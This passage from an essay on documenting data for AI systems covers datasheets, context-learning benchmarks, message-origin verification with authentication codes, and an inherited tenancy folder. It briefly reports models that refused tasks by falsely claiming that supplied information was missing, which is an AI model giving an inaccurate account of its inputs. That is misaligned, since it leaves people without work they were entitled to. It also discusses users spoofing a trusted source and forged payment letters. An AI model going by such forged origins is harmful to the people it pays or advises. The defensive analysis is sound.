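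A full datasheet is a lot of work for one small table, but six entries would prevent most of the mistakes described so far. Here they are for the invented table of waiting times at three clinics:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Regional office, from the clinics' booking systems |
| Date | Visits in March 2026, exported on 4 April |
| Units | "wt" is the average number of minutes from arrival to consultation; 0 means not recorded |
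| Population | "n" counts patients who saw a doctor, not those who left before |
| Purpose | Planning staff rotas |
| Permitted uses | Internal planning; no publication of figures for single clinics |

The entry on units settles the average wait at 25 minutes, and the entry on population warns that impatient patients are missing.

Records like this are often missing. Most columns in the company datasets, for example, had no description. Even a careful record can omit the crucial fact, because its author may not know what will matter later. A datasheet for the pneumonia patients could have defined every feature correctly without mentioning that those with asthma received intensive care.

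### When the model has the record but doesn't follow it

Models also have to use the documentation they are given. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or collections of material. The material contains knowledge that is unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of a new product. The input for each task contains everything needed to solve it and averages about 10,400 tokens. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

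With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods and told the model to call a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual listed no such function. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request the manual required and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

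The scoring is strict because a model fails a task if it misses any one of its requirements, and tasks have about 17 on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. They describe most failures as near misses, which seems too generous. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of all failures, failed by a single requirement, and their figures imply that a failed task missed about five on average.

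Their analysis of what the models missed is more convincing. They separated requirements about facts from requirements to follow a rule in the material, such as adding an exact warning to a log whenever an event number is skipped. Rules made up at least 55% of the requirements and 75% of those missed in the 281 tasks. The user's request gave no indication of about three quarters of the rules, but nearly all of them were in the material. A search for passages relevant to the request can therefore miss them. None of 12 existing methods, many of them based on better searching or self-checking, raised the share of solved tasks by more than one percentage point.

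Zhong and colleagues then had each model list the rules that applied before it answered, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of tasks this way, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists from the wrong tasks lowered the score below its starting point, so the extra work alone can't explain the gain. The lists covered 94% of the rules used to score the answers, yet both models still failed over 70% of the tasks. They had the same trouble as the models that named a user's country and then chose the wrong unit.

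Models do no better on everyday material. Ten models solved an average of 13.8% of the 405 tasks in *CL-bench Life* (2026), which use group chats, personal notes and activity logs. GPT-5.4 did best, with 19.3%. In group chats, the models often confused one participant with another. On *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests how well agents follow instructions in long inputs, no model passed 25% of the tasks when the benchmark came out in June. Newer models are improving, but Claude Fable 5 later passed only 36.2%.

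It is hard to tell how much the leading models of late 2026 have improved on CL-bench. On 1 December, AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench* (2026) listed scores for only three models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Tencent's Hy3 ranked first at 23.8%, and Tencent helped build the benchmark.

CL-bench also tests, in a small way, whether models notice when information is missing. Between 0.3% and 3.3% of failures, depending on the model, were refusals. Models typically justified these by saying that they lacked information, even though it had been provided. A more useful test would remove the manual and count how often models say it is missing.

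Models do much better when given a short record of the relevant information. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-step scale used by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Models without web search or extended reasoning scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that weights the six ratings equally. Web search helped moderately. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

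Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so this was mostly a test of finding the right summary and copying its last line. That seriously weakens the result as evidence about fact-checking but makes it fairly useful as evidence about documentation, because a datasheet is supposed to state the answer. A note such as "0 means not recorded" will probably help more beside the table than on page 40 of a manual. In CL-bench, scores fell as the input grew longer, although *CL-bench Life* found no strong link with length.

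### Verifying where a message came from

Anyone who can edit a record can also write a false one. Kawada and Kellis prove that a model cannot solve this problem by reading more carefully. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that a message could have come from either a calculator or a user, and that both could produce exactly the same text.
2. A reader who has only the text must respond to it in the same way in both cases, because nothing in the input differs.
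3. Any extra trust that the reader gives to calculators therefore also goes to a user who copies a calculator's wording.

They also calculate how often the best possible reader would be wrong. If both origins are equally likely beforehand,

lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how much the texts from the two origins differ. It is 1 if no text could come from both and 0 if both produce the same texts equally often. If D is 0.6, the best reader is wrong 20% of the time. Once users learn to imitate the calculator perfectly, D falls to 0 and the reader can do no better than toss a coin.

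Kawada and Kellis found that models are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the user says it came from a calculator. They gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer, which the user either introduced with "I believe the answer is" or said their calculator had shown. Every model adopted the wrong answer more often when the user mentioned a calculator, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. The models had to answer immediately, without any working, so systems that reason first might catch the error by redoing the arithmetic, but they couldn't check a message about a changed bank account that way.

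A message authentication code helps distinguish genuine messages from forged or altered ones. The sender and the checker share a secret key. The sender's software calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and the checker repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone has changed the message, the tags will almost certainly differ. In the proof, a writer without the key has at most a 1 in 2^k chance of producing a valid tag, where k is the key's length in bits. For a 128-bit key, that is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

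Ordinary software has to check a message's origin, outside the text that the model reads. If the software only adds the word "verified" to the message, a forger can type the same word. A special token that users cannot type is better, but role tags are such tokens, and the probes suggested that models give more weight to style than to the tags. It is safest for the software to act on the result itself, for example by keeping an unverified message away from the payment tool. This advice rests on the proof rather than on Kawada and Kellis's experiments, because every origin they varied was a claim or a position within the model's input.

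A valid tag shows that someone with the key, who may have stolen it, produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. The message can still be false, because a faulty calculator can put a valid tag on a wrong answer. The tag also doesn't show what the message is for, so a diagnosis still has a valid tag when it reaches an employer who should never have received it. If somebody resends an old message, it will pass the check unless the tagged text includes a date or serial number and the checker looks at it.

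Ordinary labels are still useful despite the proof, which applies to readers who need certainty or who face somebody able and willing to imitate a trusted source. Few people have a reason to forge a column heading in a rent table, so the heading is good evidence of what the column holds, though the person who typed it may have made a mistake.

### An inherited folder

Suppose that a housing association takes over a smaller one and receives a folder of 600 files from a manager who has since left. The folder holds rent spreadsheets, emails, meeting notes, invoices, and medical letters from tenants. The association wants an assistant that can answer its staff's questions about the tenancies. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

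Before loading anything, the association should keep an untouched copy of the folder and note who handed it over, when, and from which computer. It can also calculate a checksum for each file, which will later show whether the file has changed since the handover, but not whether anyone changed it in the years before. The "last modified" date is weak evidence too, since it may be the day somebody copied or resaved the file.

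The system can then infer whatever can be determined from the files alone, such as the order of day and month in many date columns. A program can find identical copies, recognise languages and check whether totals add up. The system should record each result with its evidence, for example "day first, inferred from row 212", so that a person can correct it. Finding copies matters because five files that give the same rent for a flat may all derive from one spreadsheet. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent, a point Kawada and Kellis also make about AI agents that repeat each other's conclusions.

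Other facts can only be confirmed by asking a person. Suppose 45 of the spreadsheets follow one template, with a column of rent amounts but no indication of whether they are weekly or monthly. The system considers weekly 95% likely. If it guesses wrong, staff will spend a day (480 minutes) correcting letters to tenants, while a question takes five minutes to answer. The expected time lost by guessing is 5% × 480 = 24 minutes, so the system should ask. If it is also 95% confident about the year of an old newsletter, and a mistake would waste ten minutes, the expected loss is only half a minute, so it should guess.

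This rule could still produce far too many questions if the system applies it to one file at a time. Three questions per file would make 1,800, which would take 150 hours to answer. The system should therefore group related questions before asking them, because one answer about the template applies to all 45 spreadsheets. If grouping leaves 24 questions, a member of staff can answer them in two hours.

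Answering hundreds of questions takes time, and someone who faces that many will probably start to approve the system's suggestions without reading them. The record would then describe guesses as confirmed, which is worse than leaving them marked as guesses, because nobody would think to check them again. Every question should also allow "I don't know", since the manager has left and the current staff may not know what the template meant. In that case, bank statements may show whether tenants paid weekly or monthly. If they don't, the entry should read "unknown".

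Some files, such as the medical letters, should stay out of the assistant. Tenants sent these letters to support requests for ground-floor flats, and under contextual integrity, that purpose doesn't cover sharing them with a colleague who asks about rent arrears. Telling the assistant to be discreet is not enough protection, because agents often leaked facts that they could see. The association should store the letters where only the staff who handle such requests can open them.

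The folder also contains a letter with new bank details for a roofing contractor. The letter looks genuine, but a forgery would too, so the model can't tell which it is from the letterhead. Someone should call the contractor on a number that didn't come from the letter. Until the contractor confirms the new details, the software should keep them out of anything that prepares payments.

The figures of unknown meaning are harder to handle because a doubtful number can help or harm. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments, a wrong number close to the right one cut correct answers from 76% to 22% on problems that a model could usually solve alone. On problems the model could almost never solve, the same kind of wrong number raised correct answers from 0.4% to 16%. No model can work out a tenant's rent by itself, so an amount with an unknown period may still be the best information available.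 The assistant could show the amount to staff with the warning attached, while the software keeps it out of totals and letters.

Since models often fail to follow the records they receive, the association should enforce the important entries in code where it can. A program can block adding weekly rents to monthly ones even if the model misses the note about units. For the other entries, the assistant can list those that apply before it answers, as in Zhong and colleagues' method. Staff could then test the assistant on 20 questions whose answers they know and 20 that can't be answered from the folder, such as what the rent is for a flat whose file is missing. If it gives a confident figure for many of the unanswerable questions, it isn't ready to write to tenants, however well it does on the others.
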